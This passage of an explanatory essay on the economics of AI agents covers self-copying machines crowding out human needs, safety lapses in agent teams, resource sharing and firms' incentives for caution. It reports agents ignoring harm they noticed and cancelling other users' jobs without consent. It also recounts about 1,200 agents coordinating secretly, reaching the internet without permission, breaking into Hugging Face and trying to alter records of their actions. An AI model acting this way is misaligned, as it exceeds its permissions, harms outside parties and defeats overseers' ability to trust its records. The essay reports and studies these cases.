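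People would still own shares and have votes, though, and could use them to direct companies and governments. AI could also help ordinary people understand what those institutions are doing. The argument therefore depends on a prediction about politics as much as about AI, namely that formal rights will lose their effect once people's work is no longer necessary.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make goods for people or copies of themselves. If some machines copy themselves unusually fast, and nobody can reliably tell them from the others, they take over. AI then produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can identify the fast-copying machines, but the model shows that market competition alone doesn't guarantee production for human needs.

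### Teams of AI agents

Firms are also starting to delegate to teams of AI agents, which can do more work at once than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient.

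Both goals were impossible at once. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. With treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, the lowest possible average cost was

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams of one manager and eight programmers favoured saving money much more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all five models, so a buyer can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent.

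Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in crowds where each bystander assumes someone else will help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to ignore harm they noticed or treat it as someone else's job. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anything, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

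That fix adds little work, so caution need not slow a firm down much. But the firm has to know that the problem exists, and a team that meets its budget can look successful until someone checks how many patients it sent home.

Agents that work for different people can also share resources less effectively than one agent that works for all of them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs one agent served everybody, and in others each user had their own agent. When users shared a computing budget, separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent.

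In larger groups, many agents never acted at all. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Simple rules often helped. When agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

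These results matter for concentration as well as safety. If separate agents waste shared resources, customers have a reason to let one company's system coordinate everyone, which would make that company harder to replace. If clear rules are enough to prevent this waste, as they were at the clinic, agents from many suppliers can work side by side. Paliskara and colleagues deliberately built shortages into their simulations, so the size of the gap in ordinary business is unknown.

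Delegation has already caused harm outside the firm that chose it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on hacking tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

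### What makes caution pay

Careless firms sometimes suffer large losses. In February 2023, a factual error in Google's advertisement for Bard contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value. Self-driving cars provide evidence over a longer period, and Choi and colleagues suggest that their model applies to this industry. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year. Cruise's rival Waymo, which had spent longer testing, kept expanding.

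Customers also pay for reliability. Suppose an insurer uses AI to process 10,000 claims a month, and each mistake costs $500. Mistakes would cost $50,000 a month with a system that gets 1% of claims wrong and $5,000 with one that gets 0.1% wrong. The insurer should be willing to pay up to $45,000 a month more for the second system. A developer that released the less reliable system early might win the contract but lose it as soon as the better one arrived.

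This works well for frequent mistakes that customers notice but less well for rare disasters, because a careless firm can go years without one and look as reliable as a careful competitor. Legal liability can give firms some further reason to be careful, but a firm can't pay more than it is worth. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and consumers gain $3 for each dollar of profit, liability should be $2.5 trillion under the formula from Choi and colleagues. A developer worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt before paying that much, so it has too little reason to be careful.

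Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors check a developer's research before any accident happens. The auditors would pick important pieces of the research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't, that work would stop until they could. The auditors wouldn't have to look at everything, since staff who might face questions have a reason to understand their own projects. As with limits on speed, a developer would lose less ground if its rivals had to hold audits too.
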